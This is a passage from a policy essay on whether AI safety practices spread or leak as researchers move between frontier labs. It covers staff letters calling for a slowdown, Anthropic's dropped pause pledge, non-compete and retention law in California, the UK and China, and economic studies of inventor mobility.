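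Cautious people who stay at less cautious labs can still have a lot of influence, partly because they could leave. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. Brockman also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first to keep top researchers. If this account is right, companies find objections harder to ignore when researchers can easily change labs, at least when those researchers are hard to replace.

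A few people bring safety experience back to AI developers. In September 2026 Christiano joined OpenAI's board, after founding his nonprofit and evaluating frontier models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation says he will also sit on the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. That gives him more formal power over OpenAI's safety practices than a staff researcher would have.

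Others leave the labs altogether. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left in 2024 because he thought he could do some of that work better from outside. He writes in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because he thought OpenAI was careless, then decided that neither was acting responsibly and planned to leave the industry.

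### Growth and the pause pledge

A lab that attracts cautious people may not stay cautious as it grows. Axios, citing one unnamed source, reported that Amodei worries about recruits who come for the money, and Anthropic's rapid growth might explain why. By rough estimates from Zeki's data, its research and engineering staff grows by about 152% a year, and about 7 in 100 leave. At those rates, a group of 100 would become 252 in a year, and only 93 of them would have been there at the start. Suppose, using invented shares, that 80% of the original staff and 40% of the newcomers had come for the mission. The share for the whole group would then fall from 80% to about 55%.

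Newcomers aren't always less cautious. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months when he resigned. Nolan also reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. But it's unclear whether people become more concerned as they gain seniority or whether the most concerned employees happen to have been there longest.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition explains this better than dilution does, because several of the people who had left OpenAI to be more careful still ran the company. Competition would also have put the same pressure on a lab whose staff had never changed.

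### Letters across the labs

Staff at rival labs have also begun to act together. Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns* (2024) reported that thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, signed a letter in June 2024 asking for better whistleblower protection. "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter, had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it. The signers did not call for an immediate slowdown.

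Many of the leading signers were once colleagues. At least five of Anthropic's co-founders signed. So did Sutskever, now at Safe Superintelligence, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who spent some months at Anthropic before helping to start Thinking Machines. Three of the 2017 human-feedback paper's six authors signed: Amodei and Leike from Anthropic, and Legg from Google DeepMind. Wang says she coined the term "pacing" at OpenAI.

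Past job changes probably made such a letter easier to organise, but no source shows this. Researchers also know each other from universities and conferences, and the attack on Hugging Face had just alarmed all of them. The Irish Times describes employees of several labs meeting over private dinners and in encrypted chats. The clearest example of a former employee connecting staff is Pamela Mishkin, whose Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aims to organise people who still work at the labs.

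These ties may be useful because the companies themselves are wary of talking to each other. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the labs feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause development. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), Schulman says the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. He also wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

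### Does a practice survive without its rule?

Labs adopted human feedback without a rule requiring it, because it improved each lab's product whatever its rivals did. But a lab that pauses alone loses ground, even if every lab would prefer that they all paused. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as stuck in that position. Labs will have the same problem with keeping AI reasoning readable whenever a less readable design is more capable.

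Labs sometimes accept such disadvantages even when no rule requires it. Anthropic postponed its pretraining run in the same year that it dropped the pause pledge, but its leaders can end the delay when they choose. According to Nolan, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants both voluntary steps and binding rules that would hold every lab to a slower pace.

Leakage is also unlikely to spread caution. Someone who leaves Anthropic because of its training delay would bring skill in human feedback to a rival, and perhaps good testing habits, but would be very unlikely to argue for a delay there. People who move for ordinary reasons and still believe in their old lab's rules are the most likely to spread caution, but even they usually lack the authority to stop a training run at their new employer.

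## Can a non-compete clause hold an AI researcher?

A lab that expects a safety rule to drive people to its rivals can try to hold them by contract, usually with a non-compete clause, which bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. Whether this succeeds depends mostly on where the researcher works. It almost never does in California, where most American frontier labs have their headquarters. In London, the same company may be able to keep a senior researcher away from rivals for a year, and Chinese law allows up to two.

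A non-compete delays a researcher's move whatever the reason for it, so it slows background diffusion as well as leakage. It also delays researchers who want to join a more careful lab.

### California

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and xAI have headquarters or large research offices a short drive south. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence are also in the area, so a researcher can often change labs without moving house.

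California has banned non-competes since 1872. The ban, now in section 16600 of the *Business and Professions Code*, voids any contract that keeps a person from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business", with a few exceptions. Employers long argued that courts should still allow narrow restrictions, but the Supreme Court of California rejected that argument in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had agreed not to work for certain of the firm's clients for 18 months after he left. The court held the clause invalid even though he could have joined any rival as long as he avoided those clients.

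Two laws that took effect in January 2024 went further. AB 1076 wrote the Edwards decision into section 16600, which now voids employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored". AB 1076 also made it unlawful to put a non-compete in an employment contract, and gave employers six weeks to tell affected staff that their old clauses were void.

SB 699 added section 16600.5 of the Business and Professions Code, which makes a void non-compete clause unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue. The section is meant for cases like the one described by FW Cook (2023), a pay consultancy, in which an executive signs a non-compete in Texas, where such clauses can be valid, and then moves to a job in California. In the findings of *CA SB699*, the California Legislature claims a strong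 interest in letting California employers hire people from any state.

A court in Texas doesn't have to follow California's statute, though, so an employer that sues there first might still win an order. California's Labor Code protects people who live and work in the state from contracts that send their disputes to another state's courts. But Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) notes an exception that removes this protection from employees whose own lawyers helped negotiate the contract. A researcher negotiating a package worth tens of millions of dollars probably has a lawyer, so the exception is most likely to apply to the people a lab most wants to keep. Section 16600.5 has no such exception, and an employer that relied on the one in the Labor Code would risk a lawsuit in California.

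The main exception to the ban covers people who sell a business, including its goodwill, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. A similar exception covers partners when a partnership breaks up. A large lab that buys a neolab outright can therefore bind the founders even in California. Many acqui-hires don't fit the exception as clearly. When Google rehired Noam Shazeer in 2024, for example, it only licensed Character.AI's technology, and the start-up continued as a separate company. His contract isn't public, but no report mentions a non-compete delaying his move to OpenAI less than two years later.

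Section 16600 also bars labs from agreeing not to hire each other's staff, because it covers contracts that restrain people who never signed them. Such an agreement can break federal antitrust law too. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle engineers' claims that the companies had agreed not to recruit from one another.

### The rest of the United States

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule, similar to California's, that would have banned almost all new non-competes nationwide. It would also have voided existing ones, except those of senior executives who earned more than $151,164 and made policy for their companies. Few researchers make company policy, so the rule would have freed most of them.

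The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule banning most non-competes never took effect. In *Ryan LLC v. FTC*, a federal judge in Texas set it aside nationwide that August, two weeks before it was due to start. She found that Congress had not given the commission the power to write such a rule, and that the commission had not justified so broad a ban. In September 2025 the commission, by then under a Republican chairman, dropped its appeal and said it would challenge employers' clauses case by case. That left regulation of non-competes to the states, which have moved in opposite directions.

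Florida's CHOICE Act, in force since July 2025, is probably the law most favorable to employers. It applies to employees who earn more than twice the average wage in their county, which would include nearly every AI researcher. For up to four years, an employer can bar them from competing or place them on garden leave at their base salary. If a former employee appears to be breaking the agreement, the court must order them to stop, and the employee or the new employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence why the order should end. Elsewhere, the old employer usually has to persuade the court before it issues such an order.

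No leading AI lab does most of its research in Florida, and a lab that tried to move its researchers there would probably struggle to persuade them. Most of what they know would also stop being secret long before four years had passed.

Washington State matters because Microsoft and Amazon are based there and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have offices in or near Seattle. Since 2020 the state has allowed non-competes only for people who earn above a threshold, about $123,000 in 2025, and has presumed that a term longer than 18 months is unreasonable. AI researchers earn far more than the threshold, so a Seattle lab can still bind them. In March 2026 the state passed a near-total ban that takes effect on 30 June 2027 and also voids clauses signed earlier. A one-year restriction on someone who resigns from a Seattle lab in the spring of 2027 could therefore end after a few months.

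New York, where most of the large labs also have staff, still relies on a test its courts developed. A non-compete must be no wider than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest, and it must not impose undue hardship on the employee or harm the public. The legislature passed a ban in 2023, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it. In 2025 the state Senate passed a narrower bill, which the Assembly did not vote on. That bill would have let employers bind people earning at least $500,000 for up to a year, with pay, so many senior AI researchers would still have been open to a non-compete.

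### Garden leave at Google DeepMind

London is the most important place outside the United States for this question, because Google DeepMind is headquartered there and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft employ AI researchers in the city. British law doesn't limit how long a non-compete can last, set a salary threshold for using one, or require the employer to pay the employee while it applies, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation* (2026).

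Astley and Manterfield (2026) explain in *Andy Burnham Signals Reform Of Non-compete Clauses* that a clause fails in court unless the employer can show that it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Courts have mostly upheld non-competes for senior employees, executives and shareholders. Judges may delete words from a clause if what remains still makes sense, but they won't rewrite it. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the Supreme Court deleted two words from a recruitment executive's six-month non-compete and upheld the rest.

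Many British employers also use garden leave. It is easier to defend than a non-compete, because the person remains employed on full salary.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had barred some departing staff in Britain from working for rivals for six months, and some senior researchers for a year, and had paid some of them to do nothing during that time. Google told the publication that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively because the work is sensitive.

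The practice made some staff angry. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X that DeepMind employees contacted him every week in despair about how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. He advised people not to sign such contracts and called them an abuse of power. Former employees told Business Insider that a year is a very long time in AI and that a start-up may not wait that long for a new hire. Google could argue that the delay has to be long to be useful, because a researcher who left this week would still know the plans for a model due next spring.

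John Jumper's move to Anthropic shows how little outsiders can tell about any one case. He wrote that he would join "after taking some time to recharge", according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. That could mean a holiday, garden leave or both. Counting from his announcement in June 2026, a six-month restriction would end in December and a one-year restriction in June 2027. Mint also reports, citing Bloomberg, that Google had moved him from science to its AI coding tools, which it was trying to make as good as Anthropic's. If he has a British contract with a non-compete, that job would help Google argue that it had a legitimate interest to protect.

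DeepMind's contracts in Britain also forbid staff to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. Employees protested that this clause could silence warnings about AI risks, and Google agreed to ease it for new hires, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports. The clause doesn't stop staff from joining a rival.

### Britain's unfinished reform

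British governments have considered limits on non-competes for ten years. Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026) lists a call for evidence in 2016, a consultation in 2020 and a promise in 2023 to cap them at three months, none of which led to a law. In November 2025 Keir Starmer's government published a working paper and asked for views on an outright ban, a cap, a salary threshold and different rules for companies of different sizes.

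Koopman (2026), in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn ‘unfair’ rules are choking UK growth*, reports that 22 technology founders and executives signed a letter in September 2026 asking UK ministers to ban long restrictions on people after they leave a job, and to curb long notice periods and garden leave. They argued that companies are reluctant to drop such terms while competitors keep them. One signer was a senior figure at Recursive Superintelligence, a neolab that aims to automate AI research and would benefit from easier hiring in London.

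Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, promised on 9 October to legislate. He compared the change to the Bosman ruling, which let footballers move freely once their contracts had ended, according to LBC's *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*. The Budget that followed added little beyond saying that the reforms will apply across the whole economy and that the government will publish its detailed position in early 2027. The government has not chosen between a ban, a cap and a salary threshold, set a start date or decided what happens to existing clauses, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026).

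The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, made the case for reform to the government, noting that fast-growing companies need access to talent. *Long term competitiveness* (2026), from the finance industry body TheCityUK, argued in response that the proposals could undermine the innovation they were meant to promote. Mondaq gives a reason that also applies to AI labs: investors like to know that key employees can't join a competitor the day after they resign, and start-ups that succeed often come to value that protection themselves.

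The effect of a ban depends largely on whether it also covers garden leave and long notice periods. According to Mondaq, some employers adopted these after the government proposed its three-month cap on non-competes in 2023. If Parliament banned only non-competes, DeepMind could require senior researchers to give a year's notice and spend it at home. The government says it will consult on "the wider use of restrictive practices", and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *No Further Details Of Non-compete Reform Proposals Included In Budget* (2026) reports that the government also wants to protect intellectual property. Neither firm's summary of the plans mentions AI safety, although a ban would remove one of the few legal delays on researchers leaving a safety-constrained lab.

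### China

DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou, and ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu are based in Beijing. China's Labour Contract Law lets employers impose a non-compete of up to two years on senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The employer must pay compensation every month during the restriction. If the contract doesn't set an amount, courts use 30% of the employee's average monthly pay over the previous year. An employee can ask a court to end the restriction if the employer goes three months without paying.

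A non-compete can be cheap for a Chinese employer. Keeping a researcher who earns 100,000 yuan a month away from rivals for two years would cost 720,000 yuan at the default rate of 30% of monthly pay, or about seven months' pay. A London lab that puts someone on garden leave for a year pays twelve months' salary. Chinese government guidance from September 2025 recommends at least 50% of monthly pay for restrictions longer than a year, but it isn't binding.

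The Chinese state also limits where some AI staff can travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The next month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two co-founders of Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed the start-up's sale to Meta.

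Such limits can keep know-how inside China but don't stop a researcher from moving between Chinese labs. A non-compete covers a move to any rival on paper, but it is hard to enforce against someone who has already moved abroad.

### The same resignation in London and San Francisco

Suppose a lab with offices in London and San Francisco postpones a large training run for six weeks. A senior pretraining researcher resigns on 4 January 2027 to do the same work at a rival in the same city. In this example, the London contract has three months' notice, which the lab can turn into garden leave, followed by a nine-month non-compete. The San Francisco contract has no notice period or non-compete.

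| | London | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab can enforce at once | Three months' garden leave on full pay | Nothing that stops the researcher from working |
| What it can ask a court to enforce afterwards | Nine months' non-compete | No non-compete |
| When the rival gets the researcher | January 2028, or April 2027 if the non-compete fails | The next day |

In London the lab would probably get its three months, since the researcher is still employed and paid, but the other nine are less certain. The lab would argue that the researcher knows the lab's next architecture and training plans. The researcher would reply that the leading labs are only a few months apart, so most of those secrets will be out of date before the restriction ends. If the judge thinks six months would have been reasonable but nine is too long, the whole clause fails rather than being cut to six months,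 and the researcher starts in April. A lab that writes a shorter clause may therefore delay the researcher for longer.

In San Francisco, a lab can cut off a researcher's access the day they resign and keep any shares that have not vested. Confidentiality duties and trade-secret law still apply, but they protect information and rarely stop a person from taking a new job.

Six weeks after resigning, the San Francisco researcher could be running large experiments for the rival, while the London researcher would still be at home. Even in the shorter London case, the lab would have restarted its own run before the rival gained anything. Departures from London therefore do little to weaken a rule that slows a lab for only a few weeks. A longer delay, such as the 60 to 90 days Dario Amodei recommends before a lab uses a new model in research on its successors, would take up most or nearly all of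 a three-month garden leave.

The London researcher could also try to join the rival's San Francisco office. California would treat the non-compete as void, and section 16600.5 would let the researcher sue the old lab for trying to enforce it. But the lab could ask an English court for an order while the researcher still lived in England, and a researcher who broke it would risk punishment on returning to Britain. The researcher would also still owe three months' notice and might need a visa, so moving abroad may shorten the wait but probably wouldn't let them start within a day.

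### What labs use instead

Where non-competes are void, labs mostly use money to keep researchers, above all shares that have not yet vested. California's Supreme Court held in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009) that an employer may keep such shares when someone resigns. A researcher who received $8 million in shares vesting evenly over four years and left after one year would give up $6 million, or $18 million if the share price had tripled.

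Unvested shares give researchers more reason to stay when the company is doing well. Anthropic's value rose almost ninefold between 2025 and its listing in November 2026, so $1 million of shares granted in 2025 and not yet vested could be worth nearly $9 million, before allowing for new shares issued since. If the price falls, researchers have less reason to stay, and a safety delay that worried investors could lower the price just when the lab most needed to keep people.

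A rival can overcome the hold of unvested shares by offering its own shares to replace them, but it can't buy a researcher out of a non-compete unless the old employer agrees. Unvested shares therefore probably do more to stop small companies from hiring than to stop Meta or OpenAI. They also work best on people who care most about money. A researcher who leaves because a training run has stalled may accept a loss, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic for the opposite reason.

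Labs can also offer retention grants to people they fear losing. The Verge reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had promised about 1,000 research and engineering staff bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, paid over two years. But competition for recruits can also lead labs to loosen terms that discourage leaving. In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would no longer make new employees wait six months for their first shares, which makes joining less risky and leaving early less costly.

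California has also limited cash bonuses that employees must repay if they leave early. Its AB 692 bans most "stay or pay" terms in contracts signed from 1 January 2026. Morgan Lewis (2025) called it the most comprehensive law of its kind and noted a similar bill in New York, which Governor Hochul signed that December. A California signing bonus can still be repayable, but the law firm Littler lists strict conditions:

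- The repayment terms are in a separate contract, and the employee has at least five business days to consult a lawyer.
- The retention period is two years or less, and the amount owed falls in proportion to the time served, without interest.
- The employee can choose to receive the money at the end of the period instead, and so never owe anything.
- The employee owes nothing if fired, except for misconduct.

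A researcher who took a $2 million bonus on these terms and left after six months would owe $1.5 million, which a rich rival could easily cover. The law doesn't apply to older contracts (Greenberg Traurig, 2025), so it doesn't affect the signing bonuses Meta offered in the summer of 2025.

Taking back shares that have already vested is much riskier. In 1965 California's Supreme Court ruled that a company could not stop a retired employee's pension just because he had gone to work for a competitor. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, is more willing to enforce such terms. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024) its Supreme Court let a partnership withhold money from former partners who competed with it, without asking whether the restriction was reasonable. A lab that used Delaware law against a researcher in San Francisco would still have to deal with section 16600.5.

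In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers let it cancel the vested equity of leavers who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Staff reacted badly, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce it. A private company can still put pressure on leavers by deciding who may sell shares when it arranges a sale to investors. It loses that power once it has listed and any temporary ban on sales has ended, so Anthropic's listing will weaken its hold on people whose shares have vested.

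Non-solicitation terms bar departing employees from approaching the old employer's customers or staff. After the Edwards decision, the law firm Epstein Becker Green concluded that a California employer can probably stop a former employee from approaching customers only if that person uses trade secrets or has sold a business. Customers matter little when a pretraining researcher leaves, but colleagues matter a lot because one departure can lead to several. Edwards didn't settle whether a clause against recruiting colleagues is valid. A California appeals court struck one down in 2018, in a case about recruiters of travelling nurses, and federal judges have since applied its reasoning to other jobs. British courts are more willing to uphold such clauses for senior staff, but the clauses don't stop a colleague from applying to the rival unprompted.

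California does allow one stronger restraint, which Hollywood studios relied on to keep their stars. If someone with unique skills signs an exclusive contract for a fixed term of up to seven years, and the contract guarantees a minimum level of pay, a court can forbid them to work for anyone else until it ends. AI researchers who can set their own pay would have little reason to sign such a contract, and no frontier lab is known to use them.

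## What changed where non-competes were enforced or banned?

A non-compete clause may have little effect if rivals ignore it or employees find a way around it. To measure the effect, economists compare places where the law changed with similar places where it stayed the same. Most of them track people through patents, which name the inventor and usually the employer. No published study appears to cover AI researchers, so the best evidence comes from inventors and technology workers in general.

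### Michigan's accidental experiment

Michigan banned non-competes in 1905, in words much like California's. In March 1985 its legislature rewrote the state's antitrust laws and repealed the ban in the process, apparently without noticing. For *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) went through more than twenty pages of legislative analysis and found no mention of non-competes as a reason for the new law. A Michigan lawyer told them the change came "out of the blue". In 1987 the legislature required non-competes to be reasonable, as most states do, but did not restore the ban.

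The accident is useful because lawmakers who change a rule on purpose are often responding to something that also affects job changes. Marx and colleagues compared Michigan with ten states, including California, that they classed as not enforcing non-competes before or after 1985. They followed 98,468 inventors who had patented in one of the eleven states before the change and counted a job change whenever an inventor's successive patents belonged to different employers.

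The share of inventors' patents that showed a job change rose from 7.18% to 8.98% in Michigan, but it rose more in the other ten states, from 7.95% to 10.80%. After allowing for differences between industries, firms and inventors, Marx and colleagues estimated that the legal change made Michigan inventors outside the car industry 19.8% less likely to move to another employer in the state.

The effect was larger for specialists, with inventors one standard deviation more specialised than average a further 12.4% less likely to move. A programmer whose skills suit many industries can leave for a company that doesn't compete with the old one, but a speech-recognition scientist gets most offers from competitors. Someone who has spent years on pretraining is in a similar position to the scientist.

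Michigan's 1985 law kept the old ban in force for contracts already signed, and the state's courts refused to enforce those contracts. Only people who signed later were bound, so the effect should have grown slowly as employers issued new contracts. Marx and colleagues instead assumed that the old clauses became enforceable at once, which weakens their study, and they found the strongest effect in the first few years. Many inventors may have believed that their old clauses now bound them, which would explain the pattern, but nobody measured what they believed.

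Enforcement later weakened because judges "got sick of noncompetes", according to Louis Rabaut, another Michigan lawyer. On a scale of 1 to 10 for how easily employers could enforce the clauses, he gave Michigan a 1 before the change, an 8 just after it, and later between 4 and 6. He said employers also became less keen on them, because a clause that helped a company keep its own staff also stopped it from hiring from others.

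### Inventors who left the state

People who can't join a rival where they live can sometimes join one elsewhere. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage*, describe an engineer in New York whose former employer threatened to sue when he accepted a job at a competing search company. The competitor moved the job to its California office. He told them the non-compete "is the only reason I'm working in California today."

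To find out how common such moves were, Marx, Singh and Fleming returned to Michigan's accidental change to its non-compete law. Using patents filed between 1975 and 1996, they matched inventors in Michigan with similar inventors in the same ten states and calculated how often a patent showed that its inventor had changed employer and moved to a different state on the list.

| Share of patents showing such a move | Before the 1985 change | After it | After ÷ before |
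|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.24% | 0.32% | 1.35 |
| Ten states classed as not enforcing | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0.68 |

Michigan's inventors were about twice as likely (1.35 / 0.68) to move to a state that did not enforce non-competes as they would have been had they followed the trend in other states. In a statistical model that also allowed for industry, firm size and each inventor's history, they were about 4.6 times as likely. Moves from Michigan to states that did enforce non-competes fell, so the increase was not part of a general rise in departures from the state.

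Marx, Singh and Fleming also checked for the same pattern where the law change should not have produced it. They found no significant rise in Ohio, whose economy was declining similarly, or among Michigan inventors whose employers transferred them to another state. They also found no strong result when they tested the law change as if it had happened a year earlier or later.

Better-connected inventors were more likely to leave Michigan. Among inventors with more co-inventors than the median, moves out of the state were about 3.4 times as common as the trend in other states would predict, compared with about 1.4 times for the rest. The gap was similar between inventors with highly cited patents and other inventors. Well-connected and highly cited inventors hear about more jobs and get more offers.

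This is the closest anyone has come to measuring leakage through people. After one state began to allow non-competes, some of the workers affected moved to places where the agreements did not apply, so the state, as with carbon leakage, lost some of what it was trying to keep.

A safety rule would differ from a non-compete in several ways. The Michigan inventors were escaping a limit on changing jobs, while a researcher who leaves over a training delay is escaping a limit on the work itself. Leaving is also easier for a researcher in San Francisco, who can join a rival across town, than it was for the inventors, who had to move to another state, so a safety rule there could drive away a larger share of the people it affects. But a non-compete can block someone's best job offer for a year or more, whereas a six-week delay mostly causes frustration. Marx, Singh and Fleming also counted people,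 not what they did after moving, so their result can't show how much work moved with them.

The estimate is fragile. With 23,351 patents in the matched sample, the rates in the table imply only about 50 moves, about nine of them from Michigan after the change. Slightly more than half of the twofold difference comes from the fall in the other states rather than the rise in Michigan, and that fall was concentrated in California and Connecticut. Without those two states, moves by Michigan's highly cited inventors were still about 1.8 times as common as expected, compared with 2.9 times with them included.

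Critics also dispute the list of ten states, arguing that for most of the period only California and North Dakota refused to enforce non-competes, while courts in most of the others upheld reasonable ones. Marx, Singh and Fleming still found the effect after leaving out all moves to California. But if the critics are right, many of the remaining moves were to states where courts could still have enforced a non-compete, so the inventors may have moved for reasons other than avoiding one.

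The two Michigan studies together allow a rough guess at how far moves out of state offset the fall in job changes within it. Job changes within Michigan outnumbered moves from it to the ten states by about ten to one. Suppose there would have been 100 job changes within Michigan and 10 moves to those states if the law had stayed the same. A 20% fall prevents 20 job changes within Michigan, and a doubling adds 10 moves out, which offsets half of the fall. With the higher estimate of 4.6 times, 36 more people leave, which exceeds the 20 job changes prevented. The samples differ and the numbers are small, so the guess mainly shows that the offset could be large.

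### Hawaii's ban for technology workers

Hawaii deliberately changed its law in the opposite direction. Since 1 July 2015, its Act 158 has barred technology companies from making staff sign non-competes. According to the National Law Review, the law also lets departing employees openly recruit former co-workers, though employers can still stop them from approaching clients.

In *Locked In*, Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues estimated that the ban raised technology workers' mobility by 11% and the wages of new hires by 4%. They also estimated that, eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, technology workers had held about 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers who started in a state that did not enforce non-competes. This comparison is weaker evidence than a change in one state's law because states differ in many other ways.

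The Economic Innovation Group's *The Effects of Noncompete Agreement Reforms* (2023) notes that banning agreements that stop people from recruiting co-workers can matter in the same way as banning non-competes. Hawaii banned both at once, so the 11% can't be credited to either ban alone. The combination may be a more realistic test for AI labs, since one departure often leads to several. But Hawaii's technology industry is small, and anyone who wants to work for a large software company will probably have to leave the islands whatever the law says.

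An earlier version of *Locked In*, from 2017, used job records from thirty states and also found that technology workers stayed in jobs longer where enforcement was stricter, but were more likely to leave the state. That fits what happened in Michigan, although the 2017 version compared states rather than the effects of a change in the law.

### Patents and trade-secret suits

If job changes spread know-how, fewer of them should mean fewer inventions. But a company that can keep its staff has more reason to train them and fund long projects. Theory alone can't settle which effect is larger.

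In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei studied changes in state law between 1991 and 2014. An average-sized move towards stricter enforcement led to 16 to 19% fewer patents over the following ten years. They concluded that the lost patents were not just trivial or tactical.

Reinmuth and Rockall also used changes in state law and found a similar result. After a typical tightening of enforcement, the share of inventors who changed employers fell by 31% within five years, and by 64% at companies backed by venture capital. Corporate patenting fell by about 14%. Companies cited their own earlier patents more and other companies' patents less, as expected if fewer recruits were bringing in outside ideas.

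Patenting fell by 32% in new areas of technology, which include much of modern software, and by about 13% in older ones. Established companies also patented less, although non-competes are supposed to encourage them.

Reinmuth and Rockall tested whether patents fell only because companies that trusted non-competes more kept more inventions secret. They compared patents on manufacturing processes, which are easy to hide, with patents on products, which rivals can buy and take apart. More secrecy should have reduced process patents more than product patents, but the mix hardly changed. The test is less informative about AI labs, which can keep a training method secret even when anyone can use the resulting product.

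Reinmuth and Rockall found that stricter enforcement reduced moves within a state but did not meaningfully increase moves to other states, which conflicts with Marx, Singh and Fleming on the point that matters most for leakage. One possible reason is that Michigan went from a complete ban to fairly strict enforcement, while most later changes were smaller. Another is that the Michigan result rests on a handful of people. Reinmuth and Rockall's finding deserves more weight because it covers many more changes in the law, but it describes ordinary inventors. A small group of people with exceptional offers could still leave the state without changing the average much.

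*Can You Keep a Secret?*, by Brad Greenwood, Bruce Kobayashi and Evan Starr, found that banning non-competes did not increase trade-secret litigation, which employers might have used against departing staff instead. Employers often make both claims in the same lawsuit, so a ban may remove the reason for some suits. But most recent state bans protect only people below a certain pay level, who rarely know secrets worth suing over. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how a frontier lab would respond if a British ban freed its senior researchers from non-competes.

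### Did California's rule make Silicon Valley?

The best-known claim about non-competes is that California's refusal to enforce them helped Silicon Valley grow. In the 1970s the area around Route 128, a ring road near Boston, rivalled Silicon Valley as a centre of the electronics industry, but in the 1980s Silicon Valley pulled far ahead. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studied both regions, credited a Californian culture in which engineers moved freely between companies and shared what they knew. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that this culture had a legal cause. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, while California had refused to since the nineteenth century, by what he considered a historical accident. He argued that because Californian companies could not stop their engineers from leaving, they learned to gain from hiring each other's engineers.

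Using monthly survey data on workers in the 20 largest metropolitan areas, Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer (2006) found that people in California's computer industry changed employers within their area more often than those in computer clusters elsewhere. The pattern also held in California outside Silicon Valley, which suggests a statewide cause, possibly the state's law on non-competes. But they compared places at one time rather than before and after a change in the law. As Marx, Strumsky and Fleming note, Fallick and his coauthors warned that local culture could be the reason and that they had "no direct evidence" that it was the law.

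Critics of Gilson's thesis have several objections:

- The two regions made different things. Massachusetts specialised in minicomputers, which personal computers and workstations soon replaced, while Silicon Valley led in the microprocessors inside the new machines.
- Engineers left to start companies in Massachusetts too. Former employees of Digital Equipment Corporation, the largest minicomputer maker, founded its rival Data General in 1968.
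- California's ban had gaps at the time. From 1987 some federal judges allowed narrow non-competes, and the state's Supreme Court did not close that gap until the Edwards decision in 2008.
- The Boston area recovered while Massachusetts still enforced non-competes. In 2015 biotechnology firms in New England raised about $10.6 billion from outside investors, against $6.5 billion in the San Francisco area.

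The critics are probably right that the law doesn't explain why one region overtook the other. A comparison of two places can't separate the law's effect from the effects of chips, weather, universities and luck. Gilson's narrower claim, that engineers move more freely and spread more know-how where non-competes don't bind them, has held up better. Later studies of state law support it without relying on the Silicon Valley example.

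### From patent holders to frontier researchers

Frontier AI differs from the industries in these studies, and the differences do not all point the same way.

Frontier AI development has few employers, and most of them are close together in California, which has long banned non-competes. The studies therefore can't predict a change there, but they are more useful for London, where the government has promised reform. Suppose that 10 of every 100 researchers at a London lab leave in a year under present contracts. If a ban raised departures by 11%, as in Hawaii, about 11 would leave. If it reversed the 31% fall that Reinmuth and Rockall measured, 14 or 15 would. A British ban that began in the same year as a safety rule could therefore produce extra departures that look like leakage but are unrelated to safety.

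Senior AI researchers also earn far more than most patent holders. Many people obey a doubtful non-compete because they can't afford a lawsuit. A researcher with a pay package worth tens of millions of dollars can hire a lawyer, and the new employer may well pay for one. A rich rival can also wait a year for someone, or offer a job in another country. Frontier researchers look most like the highly cited, well-connected inventors who left Michigan, so non-competes may restrain them less than the averages suggest.

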